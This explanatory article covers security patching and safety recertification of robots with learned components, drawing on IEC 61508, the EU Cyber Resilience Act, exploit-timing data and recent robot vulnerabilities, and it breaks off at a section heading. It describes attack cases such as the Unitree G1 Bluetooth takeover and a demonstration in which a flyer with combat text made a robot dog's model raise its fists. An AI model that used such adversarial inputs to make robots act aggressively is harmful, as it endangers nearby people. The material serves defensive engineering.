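# Security patches and safety recertification in robots with learned components

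## Certified safety, security flaws and learned robots

Robots that work among people, such as those that carry parcels through an office or scan shop shelves, normally undergo an assessment of whether they could hurt someone before they reach customers. The assessment covers the robot as it was at the time, with one version of its software. If the robot is on a network, its manufacturer will sooner or later have to change that software to fix a flaw that would let an attacker in. The change may affect something the assessment relied on, in which case the manufacturer has to redo part of the work. The fullest form of this is recertification, a renewed assessment, often by an outside body, of whether the changed product still meets its safety standard.

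Makers of cars, medical devices and industrial machines all face this problem. Robots add a further difficulty because more and more of their behaviour is learned from data, and it is hard to tell what even a small change to learned software has altered.

### What a safety certificate attests

Many of the standards in this field build on IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for safety systems made of electronics and software. In its introductory guide, the IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor in a motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation around the same windings protects against the same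 hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

A safety function is a specific action that keeps people from harm. IEC's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power, a brake comes on and the blade stops within one second. A separate requirement sets how reliably this must happen, based on how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover. IEC 61508 grades reliability in four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and IEC assigned SIL 2 to the blade example. Machine builders also use the performance levels of ISO 13849, from a to e, and carmakers use the ASIL grades of ISO 26262, from A to D.

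The grade applies to everything the function needs to work, from the sensor through the control logic and communication links to the brake. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for the hardware. For the logic in the basic module of the PNOZmulti 2, a small programmable safety controller from the German company Pilz, the test laboratory's figure is 4.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 240,000 years of running. Software does not wear out, so a mistake in it has no such rate. IEC conceded that complex systems make it "impossible in practice" to test all possible behaviour, so IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers must specify, write and check the software, with stricter requirements at each higher level. Much of the confidence in a safety function therefore comes from records of work on one version, and those records are weaker evidence for a changed version.

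Manufacturers do much of this assessment themselves, but they sometimes hire outside bodies because the law requires it or customers want it. In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026), an American testing company, announced its first safety certification of a robot for public places, the shelf-scanning robot Tally, after tests that included fire, electric shock and safe movement around people. The usual standard for delivery robots in restaurants or hospitals is ISO 13482. According to the certification company SGS (2026), it requires seven safety functions, including an emergency stop, a protective stop and safety-related speed control, and assessors grade each one by performance level or SIL.

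TÜV SÜD's *EU-Type Examination Certificate* (2026) for the PNOZmulti 2 applies only to the product that Pilz presented for testing, together with its technical documentation. The test report and the user documentation are mandatory parts of the certificate, and the report lists the hardware and firmware versions it covers. The certificate therefore covers a named version in a stated use, based on a body of evidence. For a whole robot, engineers usually organize such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for the use in question.

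Some suppliers identify the assessed version of their software exactly. CODESYS (2026), whose software runs inside many safety controllers, identifies the main components of its SIL 2 release by version number and by a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The assessors examined those components only in that combination, including the version of the compiler that translates the code for the processor. A device maker or end user who uses a different combination has to assess the differences.

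### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, from anywhere within Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. It worked on the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The mistakes in Unitree's software are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, and Laflamme's working method is an exploit. A security patch is a software change that removes such a flaw. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that nobody had yet verified which firmware versions contained a fix.

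The software in customers' robots did not change on 27 August, but the robots became less secure because anyone could now read how to exploit their existing flaws. Security can also weaken when researchers find flaws in the mathematics behind digital signatures, which a robot typically checks before accepting an update. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported, the biggest US technology firms urged everyone to move to stronger encryption after AI laboratories had found new weaknesses. Any machine that relies on a weakened method becomes less secure, even if its own software has not changed.

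Hardware decays too, but at a rate that engineers can estimate in advance. An attacker looks for the unlikely case and produces it on purpose, so a figure like one failure in 240,000 years no longer applies once someone has a working exploit. The early safety standards did not cover such attacks. IEC's 2004 guide put precautions against unauthorised persons outside the scope of IEC 61508, and safety and security developed with separate standards and often separate staff. Despite this separation, the two fields share several practices. exida, a certification company, finds that both IEC 61508 and IEC 62443-4-1, the standard for developing secure industrial products, include controlled change, supplier checks and validation testing. The security standard adds patch management, among other requirements. Research on robots still focuses mainly on physical safety. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid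 Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Learned components

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. Its programmers supply many labelled images rather than a rule for what a person looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels well enough.

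Once training ends, the manufacturer can fix the model's parameters and ship the result. This frozen model changes only when an update replaces it. Alternatively, the model can keep learning from what the robot encounters at work. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists this continual learning as a separate stage after the training that precedes deployment. Engineers can test a frozen model as one fixed object with a version number. A model that learns in use may differ the next day from the one they tested, so a certificate for a named version has nothing stable to refer to.

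A frozen model can still be insecure, because the flaw can be in the model itself. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, researchers from the company VicOne showed a robot dog whose model they had trained to make a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman and raise its fists at a picture of a boxer. When they laid a flyer with phrases about combat readiness in large bold type over the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists, iThome reported in *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne sells robot security and staged the scene with its own model, so the demonstration doesn't show how common the weakness is. But it does show a kind of flaw that may not come from a faulty line of code. The fix may well be more training, which can also change how the model responds to unrelated images.

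### A delivery robot in an office building

The example from here on is an invented robot that carries post and parcels along the corridors of an office building and rides the lifts. Four of its parts are relevant.

The first is a certified safety controller connected to a laser scanner. The scanner sweeps a flat beam just above the floor. If anything enters the zone ahead of the robot, the controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. TÜV SÜD (2025) certified one commercial series of laser scanners to SIL 2 and performance level d. TÜV SÜD's *EC Type Examination Certificate* for a Pilz scanner lists a range of up to 5.5 metres and a response time of at least 62 milliseconds.

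The robot also has a person detector, a frozen neural network that processes the camera images. While it detects nobody nearby, the robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second; otherwise the robot is limited to 0.6. The detector is there because the scanner covers only a thin slice of space at ankle height and can miss a person who is about to step out of a doorway. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels about 9 centimetres during the scanner's response time. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the robot then needs about six times as much distance to brake as it would at 0.6.

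The detector runs on the main computer, which also plans routes, calls the lifts and has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The last part is an update server outside the building, from which the manufacturer sends new software to every robot it has sold.

An attacker who gets in over Bluetooth reaches the main computer and can then steer the robot, or suppress the detector's warnings and keep the speed high. Whether the attacker can also stop the brakes from working depends on how well the designers separated the safety controller from everything else. TÜV SÜD documents such a separation for Pilz's controller. It lists the Ethernet and other network modules as "no safety device" and records proof that they do not interfere with the safety modules. But the detector shares a computer with the Bluetooth software, and it is part of a safety function if the safety case relies on it to keep the robot slow near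 people.

### Delay, haste and how much checking a change needs

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in this robot's Bluetooth software on a Monday. Until the manufacturer fixes it, anyone within radio range who has read about the flaw can drive a heavy machine down a corridor full of people. If the manufacturer sends out a patch on Tuesday, that exposure ends, but every robot in the fleet is then running a change that nobody has checked for its effect on safety.

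The second danger is that a patch can do what its programmer intended and still cause harm. Control software runs as a set of repeating tasks, each with a deadline. *Patchlings* (2026), a paper on patching vehicle controllers, describes how engineers establish how long each task may take through extensive timing analysis during design. An extra security check takes time, and on the delivery robot it might delay the detector enough that the order to slow down arrives after the robot has passed the doorway. Engineers use the term "regression" for a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before.

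Delaying a patch leaves people at risk of injury from an attack, while rushing it puts the same people at risk of injury from an untested change. More testing reduces the second risk but prolongs the first, and neither is zero whatever date the manufacturer picks. The manufacturer can sometimes make a delay safer with a compensating measure, a temporary protection until the patch is in place. Here that could mean switching off Bluetooth and limiting every robot to 0.6 metres per second, which would slow delivery of the post.

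In IEC 61508, modification is an ordinary phase of a product's life. The manufacturer carries out an impact analysis, a documented study of which safety functions the change could affect, and the findings determine what must be checked again. Full recertification is the extreme case. EU product law separately requires a new conformity assessment when a change to a machine counts as a "substantial modification". People often overstate the conflict by claiming that any software change voids the certificate and that, because certification takes months, a certified robot cannot have timely patches. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) took a milder view in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap. They expected frequent updates to make slow, traditional certification impractical and proposed automated checks in its place. They were right that a full assessment cannot follow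 every update, but the standards do not require one.

Certification bodies' records support this. TÜV Rheinland's *Pluto HW / SW revision list* (2018) covers a safety controller from the Swedish-Swiss company ABB. It lists four approvals of "minor software updates" between 2013 and 2018, each with its own report, and the older versions remain valid alongside the new ones. Even a change of microcontroller in 2009 led to an additional approval and a new line in the list. Pilz obtained its latest certificates on 28 April 2026, and five weeks later TÜV SÜD added a new device version with new firmware under the same certificates. Many firmware numbers in that list leave the last two digits open, so any value from 0 to 99 is covered. TÜV SÜD (2020) went further for one Siemens controller and accepted firmware "V1.5 or higher". Schneider Electric's published list of approved versions for its safety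 controllers includes hot fixes, which are small repairs issued between regular releases.

These lists prove that approval can be incremental. They are weaker evidence that it can be quick, because they give the date of each approval but not how long it took, and the last three entries for ABB's controller are more than a year apart. All the entries also concern conventional software, where an engineer can usually trace which functions a changed line can affect. Checking in proportion to a change requires someone to know how large the change is. That is often feasible for a correction to the delivery robot's Bluetooth driver. But if the manufacturer retrains the person detector, nearly every parameter may change slightly, and an engineer can infer almost nothing from the size of the change in the file about which people the robot will now fail to detect.

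## How quickly a flaw in a robot has to be fixed

The sooner somebody is likely to use a flaw, the less time the maker of the delivery robot has for retesting. Records from other kinds of software suggest that attackers can use a flaw on the day it becomes public, or earlier. European law now sets deadlines in hours for a manufacturer to report the problem when its product is under attack, but it does not set a number of days for repairing it.

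### How soon attackers use a flaw

The median gap between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an exploit fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for flaws from 2025. These figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* attributes to Sergej Epp, security chief at the software company Sysdig. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduced the dashboard's data as of 1 July 2026, which covered 3,549 flaw-exploit pairs.

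Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* starts from the US government's catalogue of published flaws, which gives each flaw an identifier, called a CVE number, and a publication date. It keeps only the flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of the total, based on lists from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck. The gap is the number of days from publication to the first evidence of exploitation, so a flaw published on 1 March and exploited on 6 March counts as five days. The number is negative if attackers exploited the flaw before it was published. The median is the middle value when a year's gaps are sorted by length. The mean in the table leaves out the fastest and slowest 5%.

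| Year of the flaw | Median gap (days) | Mean gap (days) | Number of flaws | Share exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 273 | 19% |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 486 | 31% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 505 | 42% |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 620 | 48% |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 483 | 54% |

The median is zero because attackers had used more than half of that year's listed flaws by the day of disclosure, as the last column shows. The mean of 21 days for 2025 shows that attackers still took weeks or months to use some flaws.

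Attackers never use the great majority of flaws, as far as anyone has recorded. The median leaves those flaws out, so it doesn't mean that attackers will use a typical flaw on the day it becomes public. Mayoral-Vilches makes this point and adds that the exploited share has been falling, from about 1.5% of all flaws to under 1%.

The decline also looks steeper than it was. CISA started its list only in November 2021, so a flaw from 2018 could not appear there until about three years later, even if attackers had used it within a week. The Zero Day Clock fills in earlier dates from an archive of exploits where it can. Data from July 2026 also cannot include a gap of 771 days for a flaw from 2025, because that much time has not passed. Slow cases from 2025 will still be added, and about 40 of them would lift that year's median above zero. Lifting it above one day would take about 80, because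 attackers had used 58% of the listed flaws within 24 hours.

A more serious objection is that the Zero Day Clock treats a flaw as unknown until it has an entry in the CVE catalogue. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that a flaw often becomes public before then, so an exploit that appears in between is wrongly counted as an attack on an unknown flaw. For 2024 the dashboard showed 320 flaws exploited before or at disclosure, while VulnDB, a commercial database that records the actual disclosure date, had 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but the example is sound. If the lower count is nearer the truth, the recent medians are too low.

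Mayoral-Vilches also has an interest, as an employee of Alias Robotics, which sells an automated defender for robots. The paper uses the figures to argue that one-time security certificates are obsolete, and it tests the defender on two machines. But the figures come from someone else, and Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges their limits, including that most of the fall came before AI agents could have caused it.

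Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis on the European Union's vulnerability database and found a similar decline, but this adds little independent evidence because 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited flaws in that database were also on CISA's list. Data from Google's threat intelligence team offer a better check. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, reports the team's results for flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure. Of these, 12% were first exploited within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A journal study of open-source software that Mayoral-Vilches cites has similar figures, with 23% of exploits within a week and half within a month.

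Google's times are longer partly because they leave out attacks that came before disclosure. They are more useful to a manufacturer planning its response, since it can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about. Google also counts from the release of the patch, which creates a risk of its own. An attacker can compare the new software with the old to see what changed, and any robot that hasn't installed the update still has the flaw.

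AI is making it cheaper to find and exploit flaws. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) cite research that put the average cost of automatically reproducing an exploit for a published flaw at $2.77. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic showed its Claude models finding 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints, along with more than a hundred new ones in a single part of the Linux kernel. That week, the US National Security Agency also issued a warning about encryption weaknesses that AI laboratories had found. Defenders can use the same tools, but a robot maker that finds a flaw sooner still has to get the repair through its safety checks.

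### How long robot makers have taken

The Unitree G1 is the best-documented case, and its fix came in two parts. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme found a flaw in Unitree's cloud service in May 2026, and that the company closed it within about two months of his report. The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware, which is harder and slower to repair. When Laflamme published on 27 August, the cloud fix already blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it, but The Hacker News noted that an attack was still possible for anyone who already held the robot's key or an account linked to it.

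Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, five days after publication and at least three months after Laflamme found the cloud flaw. The firmware reportedly blocks the whole attack, though Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that Laflamme had not checked this himself. He said an intruder could, among other things, switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. He also warned that one infected G1 could infect others nearby, which he tested on two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that other researchers had already disclosed in September 2025, which could let an infection spread in the same way among four Unitree models, including the G1.

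There is no known fix for the flaws in the Hookii robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo, Laflamme and colleagues gave an AI agent the names of three consumer robots and let it look for weaknesses under human supervision. It helped them find 38 flaws: nine in the mower, 12 in a powered exoskeleton and 17 in a window-cleaning robot. *Certifying Ghosts* later mistakenly attributed all 38 to the mower. Through the mower maker's server, the researchers could reach 267 machines and could have sent commands to any of them. The three assessments took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts, but neither figure was measured under controlled conditions. The researchers also rated the severity of the flaws themselves.

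The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. The exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports, and the paper mentions no repairs by any of the three. The researchers decided not to apply for CVE numbers, which they consider of little use in getting products repaired. Without those numbers, the flaws cannot enter the Zero Day Clock, however soon somebody exploits them. If other robot researchers do the same, the exploitation data will contain little about robots.

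Modern Robotics & A.I. describes two more cases from 2026. SharkNinja's robot vacuums could send commands to one another. The company corrected the permissions on its servers by 20 July, and owners had nothing to install. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, had three serious flaws, one of which let anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Spain's cybersecurity agency said in its advisory that no fix had been reported.

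An open database launched on 2 December suggests that the Vision 60 is not unusual. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built it with help from VicOne. Of its 255 robot flaws, 127 (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the other 128 may have been fixed without anyone documenting it. An attacker could use 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in or needing the robot's user to do anything.

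In both cases where the server fix is dated, the manufacturer completed it by early August without having to change the robots. A server fix leaves the assessed software unchanged, provided that no safety function depends on the server. New firmware changes the robot itself, so it needs an impact analysis first.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include networked robots. It has been in force since December 2024, but its duties start in two stages.

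The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and apply to robots already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

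The 14-day period begins only once a corrective measure exists, so a manufacturer that takes three months to produce a patch has not missed it. The period applies only to actively exploited vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them. A researcher's demonstration of an attack on his own robot, such as Laflamme's, doesn't normally count.

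The reporting platform's 72-hour counter starts when the manufacturer submits the early warning, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, but the deadline for the full notification runs from when the manufacturer learned of the attack. A company that sent its warning just before it was due and then relied on the counter would file the notification a day late.

One rule does reward a quick response. The national team normally passes a notification on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Under a Commission regulation that Springlex (2026) reproduces, it may hold the notification back if an effective protection is due within 72 hours, but it must pass it on if the protection doesn't arrive in time. The rule means fewer people know about an open flaw for a few days, but it doesn't oblige anyone to finish a patch in that time.

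The duty to repair begins with the second stage, on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risk. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ* reports the Commission's view that this does not require a dedicated patch for every flaw, because the right response depends on the risk assessment. Manufacturers therefore have some time to test a fix, but a flaw that lets a stranger drive a robot into people would justify very little delay. From the same date, subject to the risk assessment, new products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, so a published flaw could delay the release of robots still in the warehouse.

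The duty lasts for a support period that the manufacturer has to declare. This period is generally at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the March draft of the guidance, stresses that five years is not right for every product, so a robot built to last ten years may need support for longer. According to the same draft, products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 come under these wider duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The Act thus requires reports of attacks on the delivery robots already in office buildings, but does not yet require patches for them.

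Under the Act, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Sorena notes that the Act doesn't ban every combined release, but that combining them has no legal advantage. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a new feature can count as a substantial modification whether or not it is released with a security fix. Separating them also has a safety benefit. Engineers have only one change to study when an update contains just a Bluetooth fix, but if it also contains a new route planner, the fix has to wait until they have checked the planner.

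### The deadline for the delivery robot

Suppose first that the researcher who finds the Bluetooth flaw tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer then has until the agreed publication date, which in Unitree's case would have meant about three months from the first discovery. This is the time to do the safety work, because attackers can't yet learn about the flaw by studying the patch. Using all of that time would be unwise, since another researcher or an attacker with an AI agent may find the same flaw in an afternoon.

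If someone publishes the details of a flaw without warning, the manufacturer should assume that a working attack exists that same day. No safety assessment can be ready that soon, so the first response has to be the compensating measure of turning off Bluetooth and slowing the robots down. The manufacturer should then fix anything it can correct on its own server within days.

Google's figures give a rough guide to how soon the patch itself is needed. If attackers follow the same pattern from that Monday, a patch installed across the fleet within a week would arrive before the first attack for about seven in ten of the flaws that attackers exploit at all. After a month, it would do so for fewer than half. A week is therefore a reasonable target, and it has to include installation, because a patch doesn't protect a robot until it is installed. Attackers have to be within radio range, so there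 are fewer possible attackers, and that might justify a little longer as long as the compensating measure holds. A flaw in the update server would justify less time, because it could expose every robot at once to attackers anywhere.

The law sets separate deadlines for reporting the flaw. Suppose a customer shows the manufacturer at ten o'clock on Wednesday that a stranger has been steering one of its robots. The early warning is due by ten on Thursday and the full notification by ten on Saturday. If the patch comes out the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks after that.

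A week may well be enough to study and retest a small correction to the Bluetooth driver. If the flaw is in the person detector and the fix requires retraining, a week probably won't be enough, and the robots will have to stay slow for longer.

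## What IEC 61508, ISO 13482 and ISO 26262 say about change, networks and learning

The safety standards specify the order of the work on a patch and how much of it the manufacturer has to repeat. They set no deadline, so they don't rule out the one-week target for the delivery robot's Bluetooth fix.

ISO 26262 (2018) adapts IEC 61508 (2010) for road vehicles. ISO 13482 (2014), for service robots, takes most of its rules for control systems from two machinery standards. These are the current editions, but new editions of IEC 61508 and ISO 13482 were close to publication in late 2026.

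### Changing software under IEC 61508

A change starts with a written request, which somebody with authority over safety has to approve. The request describes the change, gives the reason for it and names the hazards it might affect.

Engineers then carry out the impact analysis to establish whether the change calls for a new hazard and risk analysis, and which phases of the software's development they must repeat. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, a supplier's guide to changing the emergency shutdown systems of industrial plants, adds practical items such as tests, competent staff, schedule and cost. The manufacturer may authorise the change only on the basis of this analysis, so it must study the effects of a patch to safety-related software before shipping it.

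If the change has no effect on functional safety, the engineers record that finding and don't need to repeat any phases. Otherwise they return to the appropriate phase of the safety lifecycle and repeat every later phase. The lifecycle runs from the safety requirements through design, coding and testing to validation of the finished system. To add a missing length check to the Bluetooth driver, the engineers might return only to the coding phase. If they add an encryption step that takes processor time from other tasks, they might have to return to the design phase, where they set the timing.

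How thoroughly they must retest depends on the safety integrity level. IEC 61508 marks techniques as recommended or highly recommended for each level, and a manufacturer that omits a highly recommended one has to justify the omission to the assessor. The 2010 edition grades the main techniques for a software change like this:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
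| Verify the changed module again | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Verify the affected modules again | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Validate the complete system again | no recommendation | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Regression validation | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

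Verification means checking that a piece of software meets its design, and validation means checking that the whole system meets its safety requirements. The two kinds of validation at the bottom of the table are alternatives, so even at SIL 3 a manufacturer can choose regression validation, in which engineers repeat selected earlier tests to see whether the change has broken anything. The manufacturer then has to show that these tests cover everything the change could have affected. For a driver, an engineer can show this by following function calls and shared data through the code.

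An independent party must also assess the result. For the development phases, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires at least an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies when the design is complex or the technology is new to the manufacturer, which would often be true of a neural network.

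Under the standard, an in-house department can therefore sometimes assess a change at SIL 2 or SIL 3. Certification is separate from this assessment. IEC leaves it to independent certification bodies, according to the foreword of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of the third edition. If TÜV SÜD has certified a controller, for example, TÜV SÜD's terms determine whether the certificate still covers a patched version.

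Whether any of this applies to the Bluetooth driver also depends on the robot's design. Under IEC's draft, operating systems, communication software and firmware are safety-related if they form part of a safety-related system. If the safety case relies on the person detector, the manufacturer has to treat the Bluetooth driver on the same computer as safety-related too, unless it can show that the driver cannot interfere with the detector.

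The manufacturer has to keep records throughout. The software checklist from the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, includes the details of every modification, its approval and a justification that refers to the impact analysis. The manufacturer must also keep master copies of the software and its data for as long as the released version is in service. For the person detector, this includes both the model's parameters and the code around it. Repeating the training would also require the training images and settings.

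The request and its approval need not take more than an hour or two. The impact analysis is quick if existing records show which modules exchange data; otherwise engineers have to work this out from the code, which is slow. The longest steps are likely to be the tests on physical robots and the wait for an assessor from outside the team. A manufacturer can shorten both by automating tests and arranging in advance for an assessor to be available at short notice.

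### Attackers and networks under IEC 61508

IEC's 2004 guide left precautions against unauthorised people to others. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 included attackers in the hazard and risk analysis but did little more to address them.

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter that collects the relevant clauses, describes how an intruder can undermine a safety analysis. An intruder can create a hazard or stop a safety function from working, as the Bluetooth attacker on the delivery robot could. Less obviously, an intruder can make a hazardous event more frequent than analysts assumed. In the chapter's example, experts expect a chemical reactor to overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder overheats it every day, the calculation behind its protection no longer holds, even if every protective device works.

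The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires analysts to look for hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such an action is foreseeable, the manufacturer "should" carry out a security threat analysis, and if that identifies threats, the manufacturer "should" analyse vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The notes refer to IEC 62443, the series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on both analyses. The hardware part of IEC 61508 has no clause on security. On security, the software part requires only that the safety manual describe any measures the developer has taken.

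The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to make a system more secure. It argues that the standard's clauses would not have eliminated any of the weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House reported at nuclear plants in 2015, which included unchanged default passwords and software updates that contained malware. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, has required a security risk assessment since 2016.

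The criticism is fair as a reading of IEC 61508 alone. But IEC has taken more than 15 years to revise this standard, and attack methods change much faster, so there is a case for keeping the details in IEC 62443. A manufacturer that follows both series has two processes for one patch, though they overlap. IEC 62443-4-1 requires developers to check that a security update does not cause regressions, which is also the purpose of much of the retesting under IEC 61508. Unlike IEC 61508, it also requires them to set their own time frames for delivering updates.

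Two shorter documents connect the fields. IEC TR 63069 (2019) is a technical report, which informs but contains no requirements. It explains how to apply IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to the same system, on the principle that security measures should protect safety functions and that safety and security measures should not weaken each other. The harmful patch in the delivery robot example would break that principle, because its security check delays an order to slow down. IEC TS 63074 (2023) is a technical specification, which may contain requirements but has less standing than a full international standard. It identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for a machine's safety-related control system.

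### Learned software under IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. The entry refers to software that diagnoses a fault in the system and chooses a response, not to a network that finds people in camera images. The standard makes no recommendation on the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A manufacturer may still use a technique that is not recommended if it explains why and the assessor agrees, so IEC 61508 does not ban artificial intelligence, although people sometimes describe it that way.

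The bigger obstacle is the method that the rest of the software part prescribes. Engineers specify what the software must do, design it accordingly and check the result of each phase against the one before. A learned person detector has no such specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the final draft of the technical report TR 5469, lists this among the problems of testing learned software, along with the difficulty of separating one part of a model's behaviour from the rest.

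Under IEC 61508, a retrained detector can be handled as one changed module. The engineers go back to the training and repeat every step after it. They can choose regression validation only if they can justify leaving some tests out, and they can't find out which people the new version might miss by tracing code. Unless they have another basis for deciding which tests to leave out, they have to test the detector as if it were new.

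#### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published that January as TR 5469, offers a scheme for deciding how far existing safety standards can apply to a component that uses AI. One half of the scheme is the usage level, which describes what the component does in relation to the safety functions. The definitions below come from the final draft, and the examples apply them to the delivery robot.

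| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | The detector controls the speed limit and the safety case relies on it |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs that the laser scanner is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI agent writes code that decides when to brake |
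| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | An AI agent writes code that records braking times |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The detector slows the robot as an extra precaution |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of separation and control | A voice assistant runs in an isolated part of the computer |

The other half is the technology class. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. In class II those standards are not enough, but engineers can still identify the properties that the technology needs and methods that achieve them. In class III engineers cannot identify such properties and methods. The class therefore depends on the available methods as much as on the technology, so a class III network could move to class II if somebody finds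 a good way to test it.

The person detector appears twice in the table because its level depends on the safety case. One of ISO/IEC's examples for level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Slowing down near people does this, because the scanner then has to trigger the brakes less often. But level C also requires that a failure of the AI would not be critical to keeping the risk acceptable, so to use level C the manufacturer would have to show that the robot is safe enough at 1.5 metres per second even if the detector never registers anybody.

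That would be hard to show for this robot, because the detector is there to make up for what the scanner misses. If the manufacturer relies on it for that, the detector belongs in level A1, whatever its label in the design documents. It can't be in level D, because it changes the speed from which the safety controller has to stop the robot.

The detector is a plausible candidate for class II. It has frozen parameters and a narrow task in indoor corridors, and the manufacturer can define measurable properties, such as the share of people it misses at a given distance. A detector that kept learning in use would be much harder to classify, because its behaviour would change after testing.

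The level strongly affects how quickly the manufacturer can replace a flawed model. At level C, the manufacturer still has to check that the new detector doesn't interfere with the safety functions, but the safety case holds even if the detector performs badly. At level A1, a worse detector makes the robot less safe, so the manufacturer needs evidence of the detector's performance before release.

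TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot conform to it. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements in one part, with guidance and examples in two others. According to BSI, the British standards body, the joint working group writing it brings together ISO and IEC's committee for AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The examples cover machine learning in particular, and the document also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the vote on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. Further stages remained before publication.

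### The third edition of IEC 61508

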